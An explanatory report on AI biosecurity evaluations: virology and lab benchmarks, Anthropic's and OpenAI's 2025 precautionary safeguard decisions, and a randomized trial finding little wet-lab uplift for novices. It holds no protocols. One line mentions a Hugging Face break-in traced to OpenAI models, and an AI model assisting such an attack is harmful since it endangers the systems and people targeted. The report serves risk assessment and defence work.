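No publicly known biological attack has depended on help from AI, so biology has no event comparable to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI eventually traced to its own models. Nobody can therefore measure a biology test's lead time in the usual way. The nearest substitute is an uplift trial, which measures how much more people achieve with AI than similar people do without it. If novices did much better in a laboratory with AI, that would be a real capability shift, even without an attack.

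### What the tests ask and how models scored

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, VCT has 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Of these, 172 need images, and none contains explicitly hazardous material. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues explain that each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who guessed at five statements would get all five right about 3% of the time. The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

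LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has multiple-choice questions about ordinary biology research. The four tasks that matter most here cover reading figures, understanding protocols, working with DNA sequences, and planning how to assemble and copy DNA.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its questions cover knowledge related to weapons but leave out the most dangerous details. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers use WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, so they aim for a low score on WMDP with no loss on MMLU. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI listed WMDP among the biology tests that informed their decisions in 2025.

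The table shows results from 2025, mostly from Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

| Test | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virologists averaged 22.1% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) beat the average; o3 (April) beat 94% of the virologists |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio | Average of 40% | All the models OpenAI compared in July beat the average, even GPT-4o from 2024 |
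| Four LAB-Bench tasks | A human baseline for each | Claude Opus 4 (May) matched or beat it on three, but was far below it on figures |
| 108 LAB-Bench protocol questions, changed to open answers | Median of 42% among 19 PhD scientists | All the models OpenAI compared in July scored lower |
| OpenAI's unpublished questions on hands-on know-how | 63% at the 80th percentile of PhD experts; 80% for their consensus | All the models OpenAI compared in July scored between the two |

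Models looked much less expert when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, requires written answers and makes models find information in papers and files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, depending on the model.

### Ruling a danger out or showing that it is present

Anthropic divides its safety tests into two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a dangerous level, because a model that fails it lacks something the danger requires. A rule-in test can show that a model has reached that level, and usually requires a trial with people. A written driving test is a rule-out test, because anyone who fails it isn't ready to drive, but passing it doesn't show that a person can handle a car.

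While models scored below virologists on VCT, a company could cite the result as a reason not to worry. Once models scored higher than virologists, the test no longer gave that reassurance, but it still didn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with AI.

Companies try to leave a safety margin by setting warning thresholds below the level of ability that worries them, because a model's abilities may grow between tests and testers may not get its best performance. In Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning, for example, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic judged that the risk would be acceptable if the group with Claude scored up to 2.8 times as high as the other, and significantly greater at 5 times. A result between those limits would be inconclusive.

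The group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. This was just inside the acceptable range, but each score was uncertain by plus or minus 13 points. The ratio could therefore be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), so Anthropic had good reason not to treat 2.5 as proof of safety.

No model could have reached the upper limit in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, and the limit was a ratio of 5. Anthropic's alternative limit was a raw gain of 0.8, but the largest possible gain was 0.75. The trial could therefore help to rule out the danger but could not show that it was present.

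Most companies had not committed to any such numbers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on quantitative risk thresholds. Many policies used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for how well its safeguards against misuse must work. These grades cover written commitments, not what companies do in practice.

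### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic's safety policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own safeguards. ASL-3 applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3 safeguards. But its progress suggested that later models would soon be close to the threshold, so the company decided to apply the safeguards to its next leading model whether or not tests showed they were needed.

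That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic strengthened its protection against theft of the model and added classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards but could not rule it out, and that it might later remove them.

Several results supported the decision. Planning uplift had risen from 1.53 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 times with Opus 4. Biodefence experts from the consulting firm Deloitte found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. On two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic's thresholds for those tasks were 0.5 for ruling out the danger and 0.8 for ruling it in.

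Other results were more reassuring. Everyone in the planning trial made critical errors, even with Claude's help. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and the previous model's 18. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded it by hand.

VCT did not determine Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic regarded the test as saturated because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not needed those safeguards, had already beaten the virologists' average. Beating that average therefore did not distinguish the model that Anthropic chose to protect from the one before it.

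### OpenAI's "High" classification in July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI's new ChatGPT agent became the first model the company treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it argued that earlier models had been "on the cusp" and that several small gains could together take a model over the threshold, even if none of them looked important alone.

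The agent's scores did not show a clear advance over earlier models. It did no better than they did on the 350 virology questions, and although it had the best score on the open protocol questions, it was still below the median scientist. Better evidence of a change came from SecureBio's testers, who used the agent and found that it could gather obscure information and handle requests with many parts better than o3. On ten very hard questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

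Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours using a version without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They expected inexperienced users to still need practical skills and judgement, partly because some of its errors could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work.

Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that a release without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure the model was dangerous. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary classification.

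### What novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

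The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three model the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August, so the trial tested two of the models that the companies had just treated as potentially dangerous.

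Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

The trial's designers had assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, while outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The ratios between these rates, 2.1 and 2.3, are both inside the trial's confidence interval, so AI may have doubled the novices' small chance of success, as people expected. But the trial counts strongly against the absolute benefit they expected, and AI did not turn the novices into competent virologists. A rough calculation from the counts puts the difference in success rates between minus 9 and plus 6 percentage points,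 well short of the forecasters' 15.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

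### How a model can beat virologists and help so little

Zhang and colleagues' trial gave a very different result because its tasks were all on paper or a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

Much of the difference between the two trials comes from steps that a written question leaves out. Experts write VCT's questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts, but a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Even on written tasks, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using all of the models' ability. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never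 uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing a task and can't easily learn from text, is only part of the explanation, as Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) show in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The original study had counted 56 of the 77 participants as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

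The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Bad advice from the models had stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. If all 60 participants who requested materials had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, because those who went wrong early may also have been less skilled at lab work, and the DNA task was only one of three.

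### Why the result may not hold for the models of late 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If bad advice was a large part of what held participants back, a repeat of the trial could show more uplift. A lack of hands-on skill would still limit the gain, because better advice can't completely make up for it.

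Newer tests suggest that judgement remains a weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give.

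Newer trials have mostly tested planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon in which non-experts wrote attack plans with and without AI. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with AI. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. Reflection's small planning trial found no material uplift from its Beam model, but it compared Beam with another AI model, Kimi K3, so it can't show how much either model helps beyond what people can find on the internet. According to Reflection's report, laboratory trials of stronger models are under way.

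The planning ratio of 2.53, the paper-test ratio of 4.16 and the laboratory estimate of 1.42 cannot be read as a trend, because they measure different things and come from different groups of people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work.

### Early warning or false alarm

The trial is good evidence of a false alarm, if the alarm was that novices with AI could already do dangerous laboratory work in mid-2025. Models had been outscoring virologists on written tests for months, but they gave novices little or no practical benefit in the trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's result and each other's estimates.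 One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

But both companies had said only that they could no longer rule the danger out, which was correct on the evidence they had. Waiting for better evidence before adding safeguards would also have meant releasing the models without them. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4, and four new leading models came out while it was running. If it had found a large effect, people would already have had nine months of unprotected access to Opus 4.

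METR's author also concludes that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because building them takes months. The precautions had drawbacks, since classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientists and use extra computing power. But they were reasonable even if Opus 4 turns out to have been harmless, because Anthropic could remove unnecessary safeguards, while nobody could undo a pandemic. The lack of an attack since then doesn't show whether the safeguards were needed, because they may have prevented one or there may never have been a danger.

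The case that VCT itself gave early warning is weaker. It gave a reason to start trials, but its scores could not show how close the danger was, and its expert level did not separate the models that needed protection from those that didn't. Its lead time is still unknown. VCT appeared in April 2025, when models already scored above the virologists' average, and the trial found no large benefit by the end of August. If a laboratory trial of the models available in December 2026 found a large benefit, VCT's lead would be between 4 and 20 months. If novices still gained little, the claim that VCT gave early warning would be much harder to defend.
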